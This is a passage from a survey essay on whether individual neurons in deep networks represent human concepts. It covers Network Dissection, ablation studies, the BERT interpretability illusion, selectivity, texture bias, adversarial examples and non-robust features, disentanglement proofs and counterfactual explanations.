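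Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, showed that this claim was too strong. They removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on one set of reviews and fell by less than 0.7 points on three others. A classifier with 100 randomly chosen neurons was usually more accurate than one with the sentiment neuron alone. Other neurons therefore also carried much of the information about sentiment. Freiesleben cites this work as evidence that removing seemingly meaningful neurons has little effect on performance. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier, not from the network that generated the reviews, so the network itself may still have used it.

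They also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of short test reviews cut the accuracy of the classifier with all 4,096 neurons from 91.76% to 52.17% on one set. A person would still recognize a scathing review as negative with that word added. Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as tracking the local sentiment of the text as the network reads it, which is narrower than the opinion of the whole review. They suggested that the type of network may have helped a single neuron match sentiment, because some of the network's operations act on each neuron separately.

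Some neurons in CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI trained on images and accompanying text, respond to the same subject in very different forms. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider". The paper compares it to a human neuron that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. An older image network had a neuron for people's faces, but it did not respond much to drawings of faces. Goh told Axios that most of CLIP's neurons show some evidence of responding across such forms (*Seeing like an AI*, 2021).

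A photograph of a costume and the word "spider" have almost no visual pattern in common, so a simple filter, like the one that separated many of Le and colleagues' faces from other images, could not connect them. The neuron is therefore better evidence of an abstract concept than the face neuron was. Still, it responds to both a superhero and an animal, so it seems to represent a theme rather than either concept. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, discovered that some neurons respond to different things at medium activations than at strong ones. For those neurons, the images that produce the strongest activations show only part of what the neuron responds to.

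### Network Dissection

Striking examples do not show how common concept-matching neurons are. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the viewer's judgement with a score that a computer can calculate for every neuron.

The method relies on a feature of convolutional networks, which apply each neuron's weights at every position in the image. A neuron therefore produces a grid of activations that indicates where in the image it responds. Bau and colleagues compared these places with the places where a concept appears:

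1. They combined several image collections into one set with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.
2. They ran all the images through the network and set a threshold for each neuron so that only the top 0.5% of its activations, across all images and positions, exceeded it.
3. They enlarged the neuron's grid to the size of the image and marked the region above the threshold.
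4. They compared that region with the labelled region for each concept by calculating the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. They added up each count over the images before dividing.
5. They labelled the neuron with its best-scoring concept and called it a detector if the score was above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's region covers 200 pixels, the region labelled "lamp" covers 300, and 60 pixels are in both. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 60 = 440 pixels, so the score is 60/440, or 0.14, and the neuron qualifies as a lamp detector. Yet only 30% of its region falls on lamps, and it covers only 20% of the lamp area. With regions of these sizes, an overlap of 20 pixels would be enough to qualify.

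Raters looked at the images that most activated each neuron people had found interpretable in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. The kinds of concept also changed from layer to layer. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues reported that raters found 57 interpretable neurons in the first layer, of which 36 responded to colours, 19 to textures and two to objects. In the last convolutional layer, they found 194 out of 256, 114 of which responded to objects. This supports the progression from simple patterns to objects that LeCun and colleagues had described in 2015.

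Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons match concepts better than random combinations of neurons do. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had found that neurons were no easier to interpret than such combinations. If most combinations match concepts, then finding a neuron that matches one is weak evidence that single neurons are special. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old neurons, and scored the new axes in the same way. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and it fell less with smaller rotations.

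Rotating the layer loses no information, since a network that reversed the rotation in the next step would give the same answers. The 80% drop is therefore evidence for the neuron claim, because training had aligned some concepts with single neurons although the task did not require it. But the test compared neurons only with random directions. A carefully chosen direction might match a concept better than any single neuron, as A plus B matched green in Olah's small code.

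The alignment also depended on how the network was trained. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors even though accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no neurons for colours, presumably because its input never contained colour. Networks that perform similarly can therefore differ a good deal in how many concepts have their own neurons.

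### How good are the matches?

Freiesleben found the detailed results of Network Dissection less impressive than its overall account. Even the best example, a neuron for trains, scored only 0.293, and he saw no justification for a cut-off as low as 0.04. In the network with the most detectors, a ResNet, only a small fraction of the neurons reached that cut-off for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching neuron. Some concepts had many matching neurons, as many as 37 for "airplane".

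The scores are low partly because the method always gives a neuron a region covering about 0.5% of all positions. If sky covers 10% of the image area, even a neuron that responds only to sky can score no more than about 0.05. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues used a separate network to mark objects in images automatically. Even that network, which was trained on labelled regions, averaged only 0.234 on objects. A neuron with a low score can still be a useful detector. The same study describes an airplane neuron that scored 0.09, but on a different set of photographs, a threshold on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, with airplanes and non-airplanes weighted equally.

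A high Network Dissection score does not guarantee that a neuron detects a concept. Gale and colleagues took the neurons with the highest scores for "bus" in three networks. Each was more active on average for buses than for other things, but none came close to separating buses from everything else. For one of them, none of the top 60 images belonged to any bus category. Bau and colleagues had defended the 0.04 cut-off by noting that other values ranked the networks in the same order. This is a good reason to use the cut-off for comparing networks, but not for calling an individual neuron a bus detector.

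An unmatched neuron may still have a meaning, because the method can only find concepts in its set of labels. Several neurons for one concept may represent finer distinctions, as the six lamp neurons did, but 37 airplane neurons are hard to reconcile with the idea that each concept has its own neuron. More seriously, as Freiesleben points out, the score does not show whether the network uses these neurons to recognise airplanes.

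### Switching neurons off

Some of the same researchers took up that question in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They switched off one neuron at a time in a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and measured its accuracy on new images.

Switching off a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy barely changed because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. Switching off a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, switching off that one neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

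With 365 classes, the largest loss will look large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the layer, and the largest losses were smaller. Neurons thus differed from random directions in their effect on the network as well as in what they responded to. The researchers then tried to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a neuron, using only how well the neuron matched each concept. In copies of the network not used to build the predictor, they were right for 38.67% of neurons, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. The concepts a neuron matches therefore give some information about its role, but are far from enough to determine it.

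Removing several neurons caused larger drops. Removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered its score by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues repeated this kind of test on VGG-16, a deeper network whose last convolutional layer has 512 neurons. They ranked the neurons by their importance for a class on the training images, then measured how much removing the top neurons lowered accuracy on other images. Using separate images kept them from picking neurons that only happened to matter for the test set. The four most important neurons for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses. Removing them lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table gives the results for larger groups.

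| Neurons switched off | Ski resort or not (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results for the other classes were similar. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, close to guessing, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it by only 3.6%. These results count against the strong reading of "distributed" that Duede used, in which every part of a network contributes to everything it represents.

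Bau and colleagues also examined images of ski resorts that had been altered, imperceptibly to people, so that the network classified them as bedrooms. In one example, the neurons for snow, mountains, trees and houses became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. These changes are what one would expect if the network relied on those objects to classify scenes.

The 2018 results did not convince Freiesleben. By his reading, removing a neuron reduced recognition of a class by around 8% on average, and he thought removing all 37 airplane neurons would probably do little harm to the network's ability to detect airplanes. The tests that removed groups of neurons make this less likely, since removing 20 well-chosen neurons could ruin the network's recognition of a class. But the researchers chose those neurons for the damage their removal caused, not for how well they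 matched a concept. In the 2018 study, a good match with a concept predicted damage less well than a preference for a particular class did. The tests also measured scene recognition. A network that can no longer recognise ski resorts without its snow neuron evidently used that neuron, but it might still detect snow.

An experiment with an image generator comes closer to what he asked for. Bau and colleagues used a network that turns random numbers into pictures of churches and their surroundings. This time they chose neurons by concept, switching off the 20 in one layer that best matched trees. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and the parts that trees had hidden came into view. Switching on 20 door neurons added doors in plausible places on buildings, such as where a window had been, but almost never in the sky.

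These groups of neurons meet both of Freiesleben's conditions to a fair degree, because they match a concept and control whether it appears in the picture. He described earlier work of this kind on generators as a strong step in the right direction. But his challenge was about individual neurons, and removing about half of the trees took 20 of a layer's 512 neurons. A neuron for windows in a similar generator also did not activate in some pictures that contained large windows, so other neurons must have been able to produce them.

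## Results that counted against meaningful neurons (2013–2021)

Some researchers found neurons for beds and sentiment, but others got results that cast doubt on such findings. Random mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons, and networks worked well without neurons that favoured one class. Networks also used patterns that people cannot see, and a proof showed that unlabelled data alone could not guarantee a separate neuron for each factor of variation in the data. Most of these results have held up, but several count against a narrower claim than they first seemed to.

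### Random directions that looked meaningful

When the images that most activated a neuron had a common theme, researchers usually took this as evidence that the neuron meant something. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether such themes depended on choosing a neuron at all. They took images that the network had not trained on and ranked them by

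φ(x) · v = φ₁(x)v₁ + φ₂(x)v₂ + … + φₙ(x)vₙ

Here φ(x) is the layer's vector of activations on image x, and v is a direction, either a single neuron or a randomly weighted mixture of neurons.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions in activation space. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, both neurons and random directions picked out groups of photographs that seemed to belong together. The paper concluded that the semantic information lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. The results also cast doubt on Bengio's hope that networks disentangle factors of variation into separate neurons.

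The experiment is stronger evidence against the method than against the claim about neurons. If random directions also produce themes, then a theme is weak evidence that a neuron is special. But Szegedy and colleagues judged the themes by eye, from a few top images, and did not measure whether neurons matched concepts better than random directions did. Bau and colleagues later measured this with a rotation test and found that neurons matched concepts much better.

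The two results are compatible if top images often share a theme whichever direction is chosen. A network tends to give similar inputs similar activations, so the inputs furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found evidence of this in BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018.

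"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" (2021) begins with neuron 221 in the language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the strongest activations came from those that began with a date and described a historical event. Among sentences from novels, they came from descriptions of people handling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but misleading idea of what the neuron meant.

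To find out how common this was, the researchers collected sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
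| At random | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, for which Bolukbasi and colleagues gave several reasons. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences from different datasets come from different regions. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the top ten are often neighbours. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others, with one averaging 1.6 per set and another 0.56.

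Some neurons in BERT do track something across all four datasets, even though the sentences that activate them most don't make this apparent. The researchers sorted the sentences in each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. As the activation rose, the word became steadily more frequent in all four datasets for 0.8% of neuron-word pairs, and steadily less frequent for another 0.8%. Such agreement would almost never occur by chance.

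The evidence against the neuron claim is also weaker than it looks, because the "neurons" the researchers tested were the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. A hidden layer passes each neuron's sum through a function such as g, but BERT does not do this to the 768 numbers, so training was less likely to align concepts with individual ones. The finding that random directions did as well as these "neurons" may therefore not hold for hidden neurons.

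Interpretations of both neurons and directions should be tested on more than one dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), for example, uses a varied collection of text to examine neurons that promote one particular next word. The prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of the collection, so the neuron's apparent meaning is less likely to be an artifact of one kind of text.

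### Whether networks need selective neurons

Another line of work asked whether meaningful-looking neurons matter to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron preferred one of the classes that the network had to recognise:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

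They then switched off neurons one at a time and measured how much the network's loss on new images rose. If the network relied mainly on selective neurons, removing them should have raised the loss most. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to raise the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the 2012 contest, selective neurons were again no more important than others.

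Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained to memorise shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as neurons were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same true labels, the five that did best on new images were more robust to the removal of neurons than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues inferred that networks that generalise well depend little on any single direction, and warned that studying highly selective neurons, or generating images that activate them, might mislead.

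Zhou and colleagues confirmed the main finding in their 2018 ablation study but interpreted it differently. In their scene network too, removing a more selective neuron reduced overall accuracy less, but it did more harm to accuracy on the class it affected most. An average over hundreds of classes hides such losses, as it did for the bed neuron. One would therefore expect a specialised neuron to have little effect on overall accuracy.

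Redundancy could also explain a small effect, as in the whisker example. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) attributes the result to other neurons in the same layer, many of which can make up for the loss of a selective one.

Ablation also leaves open whether a network had to learn selective neurons in the first place, because it removes a neuron only after the rest of the network has come to rely on it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training instead. They minimised

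loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

The classification error is the usual loss. A negative α penalises selective neurons, and a positive α rewards them. The average covers the convolutional layers but not the output layer, which has to be selective.

A network trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Penalizing selectivity at α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as after normal training. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced to about a twentieth of its usual level with only about a 2% loss of accuracy.

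Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether the networks had only moved their selectivity from single neurons to directions, which are weighted sums of neurons. They searched each layer for the directions with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had suppressed selectivity and not just moved it. But the maximum was always higher than the selectivity of single neurons, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed. Directions near the output could therefore still separate the classes well when single neurons did not.

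A neuron can represent a concept without preferring a single class. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, and the other four are vehicles. A perfect animal detector might have an activation of 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle. Then μ_max is 1 and μ_rest is 5/9, which gives a selectivity of only 0.29. Low scores therefore do not by themselves show that neurons lack meanings. Morcos and colleagues had acknowledged that they measured selectivity for classes and not for other features.

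This objection is less convincing for the most heavily penalised networks. Average selectivity in the CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.22 to about 0.01, so very few of its neurons could have detected animals, or anything else much more common in some classes than in others. Yet the network classified almost as well as before, which is good evidence that networks do not need such neurons for this task. But the neuron claim is about what networks ordinarily learn, and ordinary training does produce selective neurons.

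An account of the research from Meta AI (2020), where Leavitt and Morcos worked, compares selectivity to a car's exhaust, which varies with the car's speed but does not propel it. It also reports that reducing selectivity made networks more resistant to blur and noise but more vulnerable to images altered to fool them. It remained unclear why networks learn selective neurons if they do not need them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) offers the partial answer that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data. Selective neurons might therefore help a network learn even if the finished network could work without them. That would qualify the suggestion in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring".

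### Texture instead of shape

Other experiments tested the claim that networks learn concepts by comparing what networks and people rely on, without looking at neurons. LeCun and colleagues described networks in their 2015 review as combining edges into parts and parts into objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, doubted that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by their overall shape.

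They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture matched different classes, using a technique that repaints one image with the texture of another. One had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to assign each image to one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant or clock. People were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The table includes only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

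| Who or what answered | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The researchers built these images from pictures that all four networks had classified correctly, so a failure to recognise the original objects does not explain why the networks classified the new images by texture.

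The preference for texture came largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%. They also tested a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of repainted ones. Local detail is enough to classify most ordinary photographs, so training on them does little to make a network learn overall shape.

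These results weaken the inference that a network which recognises cats must use the same concepts people do. But they do not count against the concept claim itself, because people also have concepts of textures. A network that recognises elephants by their wrinkled grey skin uses a feature people can see and name, although people would rely more on the outline.

Later work also revised the finding about texture. Making a network choose between conflicting shape and texture shows which one it favours, but not how much it uses the other. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much performance fell. They found that these networks relied mostly on local shape, and that modern designs and training methods could greatly reduce this reliance. Networks for medical images relied more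 on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. ImageNet-trained networks may therefore differ from people more because they use small, local shapes instead of the whole outline than because they generally prefer texture.

### Adversarial examples

In the same 2013 paper that reported the random directions, Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called such images adversarial examples, and these were a harder problem for the concept claim than the random directions.

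To make one, they looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the network f give a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

The altered pixels also had to stay within the normal brightness range. Finding the smallest such change exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search that balanced the size of the change against the network's loss for the wrong label. As in activation maximisation, the search adjusted the pixels and kept the weights fixed.

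"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) showed that small changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. The method worked on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried, in all the networks they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", with an average change of about 0.65% of the full range of pixel brightness. The method also fooled a car classifier built on the network in which Le and colleagues had found the face neuron.

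Adversarial changes work because of their pattern, not their size. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits almost unreadable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left none. The changes could also fool a network they weren't made for. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data and made adversarial examples for one of them. After they enlarged the changes somewhat, the other network misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

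If a network recognised cars only by their wheels, windows and outline, a change that left all of these clearly visible should not have affected its answer. So the network's detectors for these features differ from people's, or it also relies on something else, or both. In Bau and colleagues' example of ski resorts misclassified as bedrooms, the network had neurons that matched human concepts on ordinary photographs, but tiny changes to the image could control their activations.

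Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in rare "pockets" of possible images that almost never appear in ordinary test data. On this view, they are faults in the network and reveal little about what it has learned from real photographs. A later experiment suggested that many of them are not such faults.

### Learning real labels from invisible patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial changes exploit patterns that really do help to classify images. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, such as dogs (y = +1) and cats (y = −1), a feature is useful if it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats:

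E[y · f(x)] > 0

E stands for the average over images. The feature is robustly useful if this still holds when an adversary makes the worst small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. It predicts the class in ordinary photographs, but a change too small for people to notice can make it predict the wrong one. Ordinary training selects features only for how well they predict the class, so it doesn't favor ears or tails over a fragile pattern that predicts equally well.

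To test whether such features exist in real photographs, the researchers built a training set in which almost nothing else could predict the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. They took each training image, such as a dog, and chose a new class for it, such as cat. In one version the new class was random. In another, each class always had the same replacement, so that all dogs became cats.
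3. They changed the pixels slightly until the network classified the image as the new class. To a person it still looked like a dog.
4. They labelled the altered image "cat" and put it in the new training set.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the images in the new training set look mislabelled. In the version with fixed replacements, dogs are labelled as cats, so a person who learned from it would get the real test wrong, but the networks did much better.

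| Training set | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed replacement labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The changes must have contained patterns that also appear in real photographs of cats. If the changes had only exploited arbitrary faults in the original network, learning to detect them would not have helped the new network recognise real cats.

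The result with fixed replacements is more convincing, despite its lower accuracy. With random labels, the small changes can make visible features slightly predictive of the new label, and Gabriel Goh showed that a network can gain a little accuracy from this leakage. With fixed replacements, the visible features of a dog predict the label "cat", so a network that relies on them will misclassify real dogs. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

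The experiment suggests that networks do learn concepts, but non-human ones. The patterns are in the photographs and are not just accidents of one network's weights. They apply to some images and not others, and a network can use them to classify pictures it has never seen. The patterns therefore do much of what Freiesleben expects a concept to do, but they fail his condition for a human concept because nobody uses them or can communicate about them.

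The experiment also does not show that networks lack human concepts. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to keep only robust features. They began with a network trained on adversarial examples, which had learned to rely less on fragile patterns. For each original image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until this network gave it nearly the same activations in its last hidden layer. An ordinary network trained on the results classified real images well and resisted adversarial changes much better than usual. Photographs therefore contain both robust and fragile patterns, and a network can learn both. These results are consistent with the concept claim, which requires only some overlap with human concepts. But success at a task does not show that a network has learned human concepts, because it can succeed to a surprising degree using patterns that people do not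 perceive.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small, distinctive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a network might be using something close to a human concept but detecting it in a way that a small change can disrupt. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test, reasoning that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. It concludes that non-robust features fail this test.

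Non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some adversarial examples for which this explanation fails, because a new network trained on them could not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights, and distinguishes them from examples that exploit non-robust features.

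Another possible explanation is superposition. If features have overlapping directions, activating one slightly activates others, and an adversary might combine many of these small effects into a large one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extends an argument by Elhage and colleagues. It reports that in small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. Training for robustness also changed superposition in ResNet18, an ordinary image network. If this explanation is right, some adversarial examples could come from interference between human concepts and would not require non-human ones. Gorton and Lewis note that researchers still disagree about the basic cause of adversarial examples.

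These experiments concern the patterns a network responds to, not the neurons or directions that detect them, so they do not settle where the network stores its concepts. They do suggest that an explanation in human terms may leave out part of what a network uses. Browne and Swift later drew a formal link between adversarial examples and explanations.

### Why unlabelled data cannot guarantee disentangling

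By 2018 researchers had developed several label-free methods meant to achieve the disentangling Bengio had hoped for. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee disentangling from the data alone.

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose that photographs of a face vary only in the lighting, L, and the angle of the head, T. Suppose also that L and T are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new numbers:

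M = (L + T)/√2
N = (L − T)/√2

M and N are also independent and standard normal. If one program draws faces from L and T, another could start from M and N, calculate L = (M + N)/√2 and T = (M − N)/√2, and draw the same faces. Both programs would produce any given photograph equally often.

But moving the lamp changes only L in one description and both M and N in the other. A code with one neuron for L and one for T is therefore disentangled if the true factors are L and T, but entangled if they are M and N. Photographs alone, even an unlimited number of them, provide no evidence about which pair is the true one.

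The example relies on a special property of the normal distribution, which is that rotating independent standard normal variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Locatello and colleagues extended the argument to other continuous distributions of independent factors, in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, a number between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
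3. Rotate or reflect the resulting vector with a matrix that has no zero entries, so that every new number depends on every old one.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which restores the original distribution of each factor.

The new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, but changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones, except perhaps at isolated points. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, so infinitely many entangled descriptions fit the data equally well.

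In the face example, the proof does not refute the direction claim. If a network has one neuron for M and one for N, neither neuron represents lighting, but their sum divided by √2 does. With other distributions, the first and last steps of the construction can bend the axes, so there may be no fixed weighted sum that recovers the lighting, even though the code still contains that information.

The researchers also tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known true factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models disentangled the factors. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Some models did well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without knowing the true factors. They also found no reliable sign that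 better-disentangled codes reduced the number of examples needed for later learning.

The proof may not apply under added assumptions. One is that the data are a linear mixture of the factors and that the factors are not normally distributed. Two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square makes its coordinates dependent, so a method can detect the rotation. The bending used in the proof would hide the rotation, but it is nonlinear, so the assumption rules it out. Methods can also use extra information, such as which photographs share a factor, the order of frames in a video, or the effects of the learner's own actions.

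Real data may also have structure that makes some codes easier to learn than others. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores such structure, so a model might still learn the disentangled code if its design and training favour that code and suit the data. The proof therefore does not conflict with Bau and colleagues' rotation test. The AlexNet in that test had learned from labelled images and applied a fixed function to each neuron separately, and either of these could have helped align concepts with neurons.

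## The argument that the field had dropped the presumption (2020–2024)

In December 2020 Browne and Swift argued that deep learning researchers had stopped claiming that networks discover their own semantics, and that nobody could explain a network's decisions without such semantics. They reached this conclusion by comparing adversarial examples with a popular method for explaining automated decisions. Their argument about explanation holds up fairly well, but their historical claim is weaker, because other researchers were defending meaningful neurons that same year and Freiesleben later complained that the field was too attached to the idea to give it up.

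### One calculation with two uses

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision to the person it affects with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. If a bank's network turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, the explanation might be that the bank would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. She can understand this without knowing how the network works, and she can use it to contest the decision or plan a new application.

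The method borrows from the philosopher David Lewis. He held that "if A were true, B would be true" is correct when B holds in the closest possible world in which A is true. A good explanation should therefore change as little as possible. If f is the network, x the original input, y the network's decision on it and d a measure of distance, the task is to find the input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

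Szegedy and colleagues had posed the same problem to make adversarial examples, writing the altered image as x + r instead of x′ and using the length of r as the distance. The same search works on a loan application and a photograph because both are lists of numbers. It might return a higher income for the application, which tells the applicant something about why the bank refused her. For the photograph, it returns tiny changes to thousands of pixels that make the network label the picture "ostrich" but explain nothing to anyone. Browne and Swift called this contrast the "explanatory divide" and asked what could account for it if the mathematics is the same.

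### Distance and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues had noticed the similarity themselves, and described an adversarial change as "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought the two differed in how researchers measured distance and in whether the altered input could really occur.

Szegedy and colleagues measured Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Wachter and colleagues preferred to add up the absolute differences, after dividing each one by how much that variable typically varies. Suppose one alteration changes a single variable by 10, and another changes 100 variables by 1 each. The Euclidean distance is 10 for both, but the sum of absolute differences is 10 for the first and 100 for the second. A search that minimises this sum therefore tends to change only a few variables, which makes the result easier to understand.

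Browne and Swift agreed that an explanation should mention few things, but they denied that this is enough. They cited an experiment by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel could make a network misclassify most images as at least one other class. No change could involve fewer variables, and a viewer can see the altered pixel, but it doesn't explain the network's answer.

Wachter and colleagues also suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images and so do not come from a possible world. Browne and Swift found this unsatisfying, because people make and manipulate images all the time. Adversarial images have even fooled networks after researchers printed them and photographed the prints with poor cameras, so someone could plant such an image in the real world.

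Browne and Swift wrote that Wachter and colleagues seemed unconcerned by the overlap. This is a little unfair, because their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, warns that researchers need a better account of what natural images are like before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about them.

### Why the changed quantities have to mean something

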